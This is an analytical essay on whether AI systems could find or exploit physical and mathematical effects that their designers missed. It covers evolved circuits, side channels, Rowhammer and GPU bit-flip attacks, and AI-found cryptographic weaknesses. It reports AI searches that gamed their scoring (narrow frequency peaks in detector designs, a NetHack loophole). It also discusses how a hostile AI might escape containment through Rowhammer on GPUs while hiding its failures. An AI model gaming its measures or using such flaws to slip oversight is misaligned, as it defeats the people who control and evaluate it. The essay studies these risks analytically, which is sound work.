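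After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, their program had found 50 layouts that were more sensitive in simulation than LIGO Voyager, a planned successor, even when they tuned Voyager's settings to the same frequencies. The best layout for studying what happens after neutron stars collide was about four times as sensitive on average, so it could detect these events in a volume of space nearly 70 times larger.

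Rana Adhikari, who had helped to optimise LIGO, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called one design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. His team took months to understand it. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists worked out decades ago but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the trick. Another design uses the pressure of light on ten-gram mirrors as a kind of spring. This effect was already known, but Krenn and colleagues say the program applied it more generally than anyone had before.

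Nobody has built any of these detectors. The researchers checked them by removing parts that made no difference in the simulation and relating what was left to known effects. The main search had not accounted for heat making the mirror coatings vibrate. The researchers then found that this vibration would be far too large in some of the simplified designs, and they had to optimise those designs again with longer distances between mirrors. The program also exploited their measure of success. When they calculated the sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies.

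In a real detector those peaks would be useless. A search on real hardware can exploit only real effects, but one in simulation can also exploit the simulation's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers trained an AI player inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The player learned to move in a way that extinguished the monsters' fireballs, which does not happen in the real game.

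A program from Mario Krenn's group found a simpler way to entangle two particles of light that have never met, that is, to link them so that measuring one determines the result for the other. Krenn was convinced that it must be wrong, according to Quanta Magazine, but a mathematical analysis confirmed it, and in December 2024 physicists in Nanjing reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. The design used ideas from another part of optics that physicists already understood. Krenn's group sometimes needed days or weeks to work out how an earlier program's designs worked, but he told Scientific American that after understanding one solution they were "immediately able to generalize" it.

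### Stumbling on an effect and foreseeing it

The hardware experiments are good evidence for the argument's first premise, and Thompson gives a reason to expect many more such effects. An engineer designing Thompson's circuit on paper would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. Engineers avoid this by dividing a device into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another, for instance with a clock that makes every cell wait until the voltages have settled. The effects they exclude from the design are still present in the device, so an ordinary chip can do things that its documentation does not describe. Specialists have found some of these undocumented behaviors in commercial hardware years after it went on sale.

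Thompson's circuit is also close to a real version of Yudkowsky's air conditioner. Its wiring diagram shows no connection between some cells and the output, so an engineer with only the diagram would have concluded that those cells did nothing. As with the air conditioner, anyone who switched the circuit on could see that it worked.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that once a search has access to the real world, anything that can influence its score may become part of the solution. But among their examples of systems escaping a task's intended limits, only the evolved radio, already 24 years old when they wrote, used an unplanned physical effect. Most of the others exploited faults in simulators and games. The imbalance probably reflects where researchers train AI systems more than how common usable physical effects are.

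None of these cases shows that a machine could work out such an effect by reasoning. The searches on real hardware used effects outside their designers' models, but they found them by trial and error. Thompson's program contained no model of capacitance or electromagnetic fields, and it needed about 250,000 trials on the chip itself, with an accurate score after each. The searches in simulation, such as the detector program, did predict that designs would work before anyone had built them, but only from physics that people had written into the simulator. The argument about AI is most worrying if a system could both predict and use effects outside its designers' models, which none of these systems did.

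A better search might still find loopholes that earlier ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI player that was supposed to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations. During these hallucinations, other monsters randomly take on the Oracle's appearance, and the scoring software counted this as success. Earlier programs had never found this loophole. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply and came across rarer features of the game.

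A system needs less foresight if it can learn by trial and error. Thompson's tests were slow mainly because they used audible tones, and he pointed out that a search could run much faster on a task that took less time to test. A system with control of a computer could try millions of variations on the machine itself without understanding any of them. It could not do this with living cells or human beings, because each trial takes longer and people may notice the failures. It also could not practise on a device it had no access to, and practising on a similar device might not be enough. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved on one chip gave no output on two others of the same model.

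## How long do physical weaknesses in computers go unnoticed?

Some physical effects that engineers don't account for when designing commercial computers let intruders read or change data they shouldn't be able to access.

Engineers design a chip as a set of logical rules that determine which bits come out for any bits that go in. They can then check, sometimes by formal proof, that the circuit follows the rules. But the rules do not cover electric current, radio waves or exact timing. Charging a wire so that it represents a 1 draws about CV² of energy from the power supply, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. Eight wires that change from 00000000 to 11111111 therefore draw about eight times as much energy as eight that change from 00000000 to 00000001. Anyone who can measure the current learns something about the data, even if the circuit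 follows its rules.

Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel. NC State (2025) describes one that its researchers found in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions, a part of some processors that speeds up AI calculations. To save energy, the chip cuts the power to idle parts, as Intel intended. A part that has been off takes longer to respond when a program next needs it, so the delay reveals something about what the chip has been doing.

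### Cipher machines that broadcast their messages

American engineers discovered by accident in 1943 that cipher machines leak information. The armed forces were enciphering teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2, that mixed each message with a tape of random characters. Nobody can break such a cipher mathematically if the tape is truly random and the operators use it only once.

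*TEMPEST*, a history from the US National Security Agency, recounts that a researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed a spike on a distant oscilloscope each time the machine advanced a step. He could read the message by studying the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers moved into a building across the street from the Corps's cipher centre in New York, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered about three-quarters of the text in another three or four hours.

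Bell built a shielded machine, but the Signal Corps rejected it because it trapped heat, was hard to maintain and could not be made by modifying machines in the field. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their cipher rooms. After the war most of the people involved left, the files were scattered or destroyed, and the problem was apparently forgotten. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 in the same model. American cryptographers then examined all their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated.

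The early remedies often failed. Engineers changed teleprinters so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character, so analysts could identify the character from it. Soundproofing tiles in a cipher room made it easier to eavesdrop with a hidden microphone, because they removed the echoes.

The NSA gave this problem the codename TEMPEST and kept its work on it secret. Other governments may also have known. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced less interference. In 1985 the public learned how serious the problem was, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that he could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Jeffrey Friedman wrote the NSA's history of the problem in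 1972 (Schneier 2009, *The Discovery of TEMPEST*), but the agency did not declassify it until April 2008 (Interference Technology).

### Leaks through time and power

In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out a secret key by timing how long a computer takes to use it, without finding any weakness in the mathematics of the encryption. In RSA, a common form of encryption, a computer decrypts a message by multiplying very large numbers many times. In the simplest version, it does one multiplication for each bit of the key and an extra one whenever the bit is 1, so the total time depends on the key.

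Two years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun announced that the power used by smart cards also reveals their keys. The effect of a single bit on the power is usually much smaller than the random noise in a measurement, but averaging N measurements reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√N. If the effect is a hundredth the size of the noise, averaging a million measurements cuts the noise a thousandfold, which makes the effect ten times as large as the remaining noise.

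### Processors that guess

A processor's next step often depends on data that has not yet arrived. As MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains, the processor guesses which way the program will go and works ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the work remain, some of them in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The processor reads data from the cache much faster than from main memory, so read times can reveal which data the discarded work used.

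In January 2018 researchers announced two such weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the processor to guess wrongly about what a program will do next and to access secret data as a result. Meltdown was possible because many processors, mostly Intel's, briefly used data before blocking a program that had no permission to read it. The researchers demonstrated Meltdown on Intel processors from as far back as 2011 and thought it could affect almost every Intel processor since 1995.

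Processor designers had known for decades that processors guess which instructions to run next, and cryptographers had known for more than ten years that caches leak information through timing. Several groups independently combined these two facts in 2017. Kocher was in one of the groups. Jann Horn of Google started from Intel's manuals.

Researchers have kept finding variants. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one from September 2026 that targets the programs browsers use to run code from web pages. MIT EECS describes another that exploits the brief moment after a chip clears its old predictions and before it uses new ones.

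Newer designs have repeated the original problem. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor accepts, and many companies use it in their own chips. In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation said that none of the RISC-V chips announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on two newer families of commercial RISC-V processors, which work ahead to gain speed, as Intel's do.

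### Rowhammer

Unlike a side channel, which lets an attacker read data, Rowhammer lets an attacker change it. A computer's main memory, known as DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell with a tiny capacitor, and the cells are arranged in a grid. To read any cell, the chip raises the voltage on a wire that runs along the whole row, which connects every cell in the row to a wire running down its column. The chip then closes the row by lowering the voltage. Because charge leaks out of the capacitors, the computer refreshes every row, normally every 64 milliseconds (ms).

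Opening and closing a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows lose charge slightly faster. Doing it once has no noticeable effect, but if a program opens the same row often enough before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. That bit may belong to another program or to the operating system, even if the first program used only its own data.

Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first thorough study of the effect in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of that work, says they tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found errors in 110 of them, the earliest made in 2010. In the most sensitive module, 139,000 openings were enough to cause an error. Each opening takes about 50 billionths of a second, so 139,000 take about 7 ms and can be completed nine times between refreshes. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was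 vulnerable. The researchers also caused errors in ordinary computers with a simple program that had no special permissions.

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets repeated access to one row of cells flip bits in nearby rows. The researchers who first published measurements of how common it was had built their test equipment to study a different problem, how long cells keep their charge. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, says that people in the industry already knew about Rowhammer in 2012, and Intel applied for patents on ways to deal with it that year. One conference rejected the researchers' paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next wanted to reject it too. In 2015, researchers at Google used flipped bits to take full control of a computer.

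### Successive defences

Computer makers could not replace the memory already in people's machines, so most of them set it to refresh more often. This slows a computer down and uses more energy. Even at double the rate, 32 ms pass between refreshes, which is enough time to open a row of memory about 640,000 times.

Memory makers built a defence called target row refresh into their next generation of chips, DDR4. The chip looks for rows that a program is opening unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The makers claimed these chips were free of Rowhammer, but in 2020 Mutlu and others showed that they were still vulnerable because they could track only a limited number of rows at a time. *GPUHammer* (2025) notes that similar attacks work on some of the newer DDR5 memory.

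The cells themselves were also becoming easier to disturb. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that this is because each new manufacturing process makes them smaller and puts them closer together. Mutlu says that about 10,000 openings are now enough to disturb cells in the newest chips without a defence, compared with 139,000 in 2014.

In 2023 Mutlu's group described a related effect called RowPress, which occurs when a program keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that RowPress can affect every row in one manufacturer's newer chips, compared with about 60 per cent of rows in its older ones.

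### Graphics memory

Researchers knew about Rowhammer for more than ten years before anyone studied it in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the world's AI calculations. *GPUHammer* attributes the delay to a lack of openly available equipment for testing that kind of memory. The paper reports flipping bits in an Nvidia workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

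In April 2026 two groups showed that flipped bits in a GPU can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupt the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use. Tom's Hardware reports that the GeForge group caused 1,171 flips on a consumer card and 202 on a workstation card. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, says an attacker can read and change all of the main processor's memory, "resulting in complete compromise of the machine" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

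GDDRHammer works only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier says it is disabled by default. A third attack, GPUBreach, followed within days and works even with the IOMMU on. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) explains that the attack combines flipped bits with flaws in the GPU's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU.

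Many of these cards also have error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair mistakes. In September, *GPUThor* (2026) presented an attack on GPUs with this protection.

These attacks matter for containing AI systems because they require only a program that can run code on the GPU, with no special permissions. Many AI agents write and run their own code, and some have access to a GPU. However, the largest AI models mostly run on processors with a different type of memory, HBM, and an attack that works on GDDR6 may not work on HBM.

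### A disturbance that reaches distant rows

Rowhammer and RowPress affect only rows close to the one that a program opens. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect that travels down the columns. Opening a row changes the voltage on the wires that run down its columns. These wires extend across three neighbouring blocks of memory, so opening one row can disturb cells in as many as 3,072 other rows. The researchers tested 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, and found the effect in chips from all three major manufacturers.

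In current chips the effect is mostly too slow to matter. The researchers usually had to stop refreshing the memory, for up to half a second in some tests, to see it. But in one module several cells flipped after 63.6 ms, just within the standard refresh interval. Newer chips failed up to five times sooner than older ones, so Yüksel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse. They estimate that refreshing all the memory often enough to prevent it would cut performance by 42 per cent and raise energy use by 67 per cent. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid about 70 per cent of the performance loss. The cause seems to be the voltage on the column wires, but they do not yet know exactly what happens inside the cells.

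Mutlu helped discover Rowhammer, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. One researcher would be unlikely to have helped find all three if many people were looking hard for such effects, so others may well remain undiscovered.

### How long the delays were

Most of the starting dates below are approximate. The one for Rowhammer comes from direct tests.

| Weakness | First vulnerable hardware | Public discovery | Years between |
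|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emission that reveals text | Cipher machines in use by 1943 | 1985 | At least 42 |
| Timing leaks from encryption | Computers running RSA, about 1980 | 1996 | About 16 |
| Power leaks from encryption | Smart cards, about 1980 | 1998 | About 18 |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Processors of about 1995 | 2018 | About 22 |
| Rowhammer | Memory modules of 2010 | 2014 | 4 |
| Rowhammer in graphics memory | Nvidia workstation card of 2020 | 2025 | About 5 |
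| ColumnDisturb | DDR4 memory, on sale from 2014 | 2025 | At most 11 |
| Leak from Intel's power saving | Server processors of 2023 | 2025 | Nearly 3 |

The table includes only weaknesses that somebody found and published. If a processor from 2005 has a flaw that nobody has noticed, the delay is already more than twenty years, but the table leaves it out. This makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. The table also leaves out the many flaws that manufacturers fix before a chip goes on sale, and famous cases tend to be the ones that went unnoticed for longest, both of which can make the typical delay look longer. The table therefore shows that long delays happen, but it doesn't give a reliable average.

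People can also discover a weakness privately long before it becomes public. Bell Labs knew about radio emission 42 years before van Eck's demonstration, and Intel was working on Rowhammer two years before the 2014 paper.

### How far the comparison holds

In these cases, people had missed consequences of known physics and particular facts about certain machines, not an unknown law. Physicists have understood since the nineteenth century why changing currents produce radio waves, and memory designers have known since the first commercial DRAM chips, around 1970, that cells can disturb one another. The cases are therefore not evidence against Carroll's claim that physicists know all the laws that ordinary machines could use.

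Finding the weaknesses also took a lot of measurement. Nobody could have worked out from a physics textbook that 139,000 openings would flip a bit in a particular module. Manufacturers do not usually publish the layout of their memory, so researchers first have to find out by experiment which rows are neighbours. Yüksel and colleagues controlled each chip with a special circuit board and pressed heaters against the chip to keep its temperature steady. Spectre is a partial exception because Horn could get the idea from manuals, though he still had to test it on real processors.

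This history gives little support to the idea that a machine could discover such weaknesses by thought alone, but more support to the premise that evaluators write tests from what they know. Memory makers were testing for disturbance between cells before 2014, yet still sold modules that an ordinary program could corrupt. Mutlu says that developers of memory-testing programs added a check for Rowhammer immediately after the paper appeared. They could easily have added it earlier if they had known what to check. The makers of DDR4 chips then defended them against the known form of the attack but missed a version that used more rows. A test that looked only in neighbouring rows would also have missed most of the bit flips that ColumnDisturb causes.

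An AI system could take some of these measurements without a laboratory, because a program can time its own operations and check for flipped bits on the computer it runs on. It usually cannot switch off memory refresh or heat the chip, so it would miss effects that appear only under those conditions. It would also have to hide its failures, since flipped bits can crash a computer.

A weakness of this kind can give somebody sudden power, unlike the discovery of high-temperature superconductors. A program that exploits Rowhammer can gain full control of a machine on which it had almost no permissions, though controlling one computer is far from causing a catastrophe. No well-documented case exists of criminals using Rowhammer, probably because software errors are easier to exploit. A hostile AI might prefer software errors for the same reason.

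### Has AI found any new physical weaknesses?

As of early December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have discovered a new physical weakness in a commercial chip. The evolved radio made unplanned use of a physical effect, but on an experimental board. In the spring, *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, a company that supplies technology to chip designers, said that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber had found many flaws in software but none like Spectre.

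Arteris added that they had found nothing in the firmware that starts a computer, but AI has since helped find a flaw there. In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described how the company used an unreleased model to find the flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. Although firmware runs very close to the hardware, this flaw was an error in code rather than a physical weakness.

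Ordinary automation has already found new flaws in processors. SecWest's *NEW AMD ZEN FPVI VARIANT* describes TREVEX, a program that ran about 14,000 kinds of instruction on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin. It looked for signs that a processor had briefly used a wrong value. TREVEX ran 140 million tests on each chip in 25 hours and produced four findings, including a leak in AMD's Zen processors, which first went on sale in 2017. It found these flaws through repeated trials, much as Thompson's program found its circuit.

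AI agents can now do some of the measurement that comes before such a discovery. Lyu and colleagues gave a team of agents 26 questions about the hidden workings of a processor, such as how many return addresses it remembers. The agents designed experiments, wrote the programs, ran them on the chip and interpreted the results. On one commercial processor, the researchers could check the answers to 16 of the questions, and the agents answered these correctly in 65 of 80 attempts. On a second processor, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, some of them partial. The paper reports no new vulnerability.

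The agents needed firm supervision to get that far. In one case they had to find out whether a simulated processor fetches data before a program requests it. Reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per block, and reading in random order took 15.78. The agents took the difference as proof of fetching ahead, although the researchers had turned that feature off. The system got the right answer only when it had to state its predictions in advance and a separate check rejected results that lacked a necessary comparison. A single agent without such checks was right in 17.5 per cent of its attempts on the first processor. However, Lyu and colleagues used only GLM-5.3-Flash, a light model from Zhipu AI, so stronger models might do better.

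Other researchers have used AI to exploit kinds of leak that people already understand. Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study leaks from encryption hardware whose own activity produces a lot of noise. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, says that these agents reduce the expertise and money such work requires. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says the company will use Claude Mythos Preview mainly to examine drivers and firmware, but also for "exploratory work on select hardware".

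*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a discovery by AI. Its system reads documentation for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, suggests ways in which one app might learn what the user is doing in another, and tests each idea by measurement. It found 39 previously unreported sources of information, which the researchers reported to Apple in January 2026. Even without the previously known sources, an app could identify with 95 per cent accuracy which of 100 other apps was open.

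The system proposed these leaks by reasoning about documents, so it did more than search blindly. But all 39 are values or delays that the operating system reports to apps. Xu and colleagues excluded leaks that an attacker would have to measure through a chip's power use, radio emissions or cache state. They say finding those would require new ways of measuring, new models of noise and new feasibility checks.

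## What can be discovered by reasoning from existing data alone?

Thompson's program and TREVEX both learned by trying things on real chips. A system that could learn the same facts by reasoning alone would have no failed trials to hide. Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for such reasoning in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, and people realise the pattern encodes a picture. The first picture takes about seven weeks to arrive and contains 4,194,304 bits. Physicists work on it for ten years and end up with two main theories. A second picture rules out one, a third forces a major revision of the other, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. By then they know roughly how objects move in the senders' universe, which has five dimensions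 of space.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

The story illustrates this claim but doesn't support it, because Yudkowsky wrote the story and decided which theories would turn out right. His argument for the claim comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much an observer can learn from data.

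### How much one bit can tell an observer

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, however clever the observer is. Ten bits can therefore single out at best one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and N bits one of 2^N. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and adds that repeated information counts only once, and that nobody can learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it.

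The limit is very generous. A 640 by 480 webcam frame with 24 bits per pixel holds about 7.4 million bits before compression. The equations of general relativity, with definitions of their symbols, fit on a page, which is roughly 20,000 bits of text. If every bit in the frame were informative about the laws of physics, one frame would be more than enough to distinguish general relativity from every other theory that fits on a page.

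Yudkowsky's standard of perfect inference is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every theory a computer program could express. A theory whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler theories start ahead. Once some data D have arrived, the odds of theory A against theory B are

2^(L_B − L_A) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

where P(D|A) is the probability that A gave to those data. If A's program is ten bits shorter, A starts out 1,024 times as probable as B, and B can overtake it only by predicting the data more than 1,024 times as well. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because it involves running every possible program. Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

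### Many laws fit the same frames

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a criticism of the passage about the apple. Its main point is that if two theories give the same probability to everything the camera recorded, the ratio in the second part of the formula is 1, and further frames of the same kind cannot make the more complicated theory more probable relative to the simpler one.

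According to titotal, a system could learn a lot from the first few frames of a video. Two frames of a turning apple might show that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, because points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge. A third might show that the apple's speed is changing. Each later frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

No number of video frames of falling apples would show that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on each several billion times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the system would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple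 lies out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

General relativity is even further out of reach. Near the Earth it differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, or roughly a nanometre over a fall of one metre. One pixel of a webcam covers about a million times that distance. Astronomers had to use the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight during an eclipse to tell the theories apart. Physicists can derive general relativity almost uniquely from the attraction between masses and the rule that nothing travels faster than light, but a video of an apple doesn't provide evidence of either.

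titotal also played a trick on readers. The post opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would consider general relativity. He may be right about that, since a system that went through short theories one by one would eventually write it down. But titotal points out that random typing might also produce it, and a theory is of little use for planning until some evidence singles it out from its rivals. A later summary of the story, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the milder claim that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. That is still a little too strong, because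 two positions give only a speed. Calculating an acceleration takes a third position, and testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth.

Einstein's own work is a better example of how far reasoning can go. He developed general relativity between 1907 and 1915 with hardly any observations that contradicted Newton. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses this to argue that discovery takes more than finding patterns in data, and that language models still cannot invent new explanations. But Einstein had Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light to build on. He also saw what it might mean that a body's weight is exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed, an odd fact that other physicists had already tested to one part in 20 million.

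Yudkowsky is probably right that people draw far fewer conclusions from their data than they could, and titotal is right that the data must bear on the question. As titotal concedes, an AI system would have much more data than a few frames. Developers train these systems on much of what people have published, including the results of several centuries of experiments.

### Mathematics needs no laboratory

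titotal's objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics. Every theorem follows from axioms that anyone can read, so a system that can reason well enough needs no new observations. To keep messages secret or prove who sent them, cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. AI systems made several discoveries about such problems in 2026.

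Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard that would stay secure against quantum computers. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.

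HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key describes a lattice in a scrambled way, and anyone who can unscramble it can forge signatures. Some lattices have symmetries. A grid of squares, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice if they could find it, but nobody had established whether finding one was feasible until Claude did so.

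For HAWK-256, a small version, the discovery cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code would take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The larger versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack, but their designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and no working systems depended on it.

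The supervising researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organisation. Several copies of the model read the literature, argued with one another and ran calculations. One copy rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another later got it to work. The copies used only ordinary computers.

Anthropic also asked Claude to attack AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. At first the model declined, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After some encouragement, it found a way to make the best attack 200 to 800 times faster on a weakened version of AES that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is still impractical because it requires 2^105 chosen messages.

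People have also made discoveries like the one about HAWK. In 2022 two mathematicians in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so it had been available the whole time specialists were testing SIKE.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October, AI systems refuted an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for almost thirty years. The assumption concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

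Trying every setting takes 2^n steps in the worst case. Researchers have found better methods that take about 1.31^n steps, but that number still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth could not be avoided. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis is about the worst case; many real puzzles are much easier.

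OpenAI's model found a method that eventually beats every such bound, however small δ is. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal version of Claude had discovered. Computers checked both proofs. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof unreadable, so the reviewers produced a clearer one before publication.

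The discovery has no direct practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. But many theorists had relied on the hypothesis to prove that other problems were hard, and those results have now lost their support. Other researchers have already used the refutation to slightly speed up attacks on some lattices.

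### Attacks on lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published a more surprising result about lattices, this time for quantum computers. NIST's two main standards for resisting such computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep the keys small. An internal Claude model found that a quantum computer could exploit this structure.

For a fixed number of components, the time its method needs grows quasi-polynomially, roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of each component. With n = 1,000 and a base-2 logarithm, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while the exponential 2^n is about 10³⁰¹. The attacks that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis run on ordinary computers, but their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

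These figures leave out the constants, which are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, estimated the total number of operations in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need fewer operations but are also impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding components while n stays at 256, which makes the new method much slower. Still, the panel expected people to improve the attack soon. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the finding lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

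Some specialists had seen a risk in the extra structure. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking colleagues in 2022 why they did not accept larger keys to get a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His suspicion was correct, but he could not tell from it what the weakness was. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

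### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Neither HAWK nor the lattice result put anyone's data in immediate danger. On 5 December, however, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but did not affect NIST's newer standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

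The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret. They told the US government first. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

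Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery independently of the companies. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

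These cases fit the first two premises of the argument about AI, and its step from what people know to what they test. Nobody has proved that any widely used public-key system is secure. Cryptographers approve a system after many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so the approval depends partly on what those people know. The mathematical weaknesses already existed when experts approved the affected algorithms, but the reviewers could not have tested for an attack that none of them had thought of.

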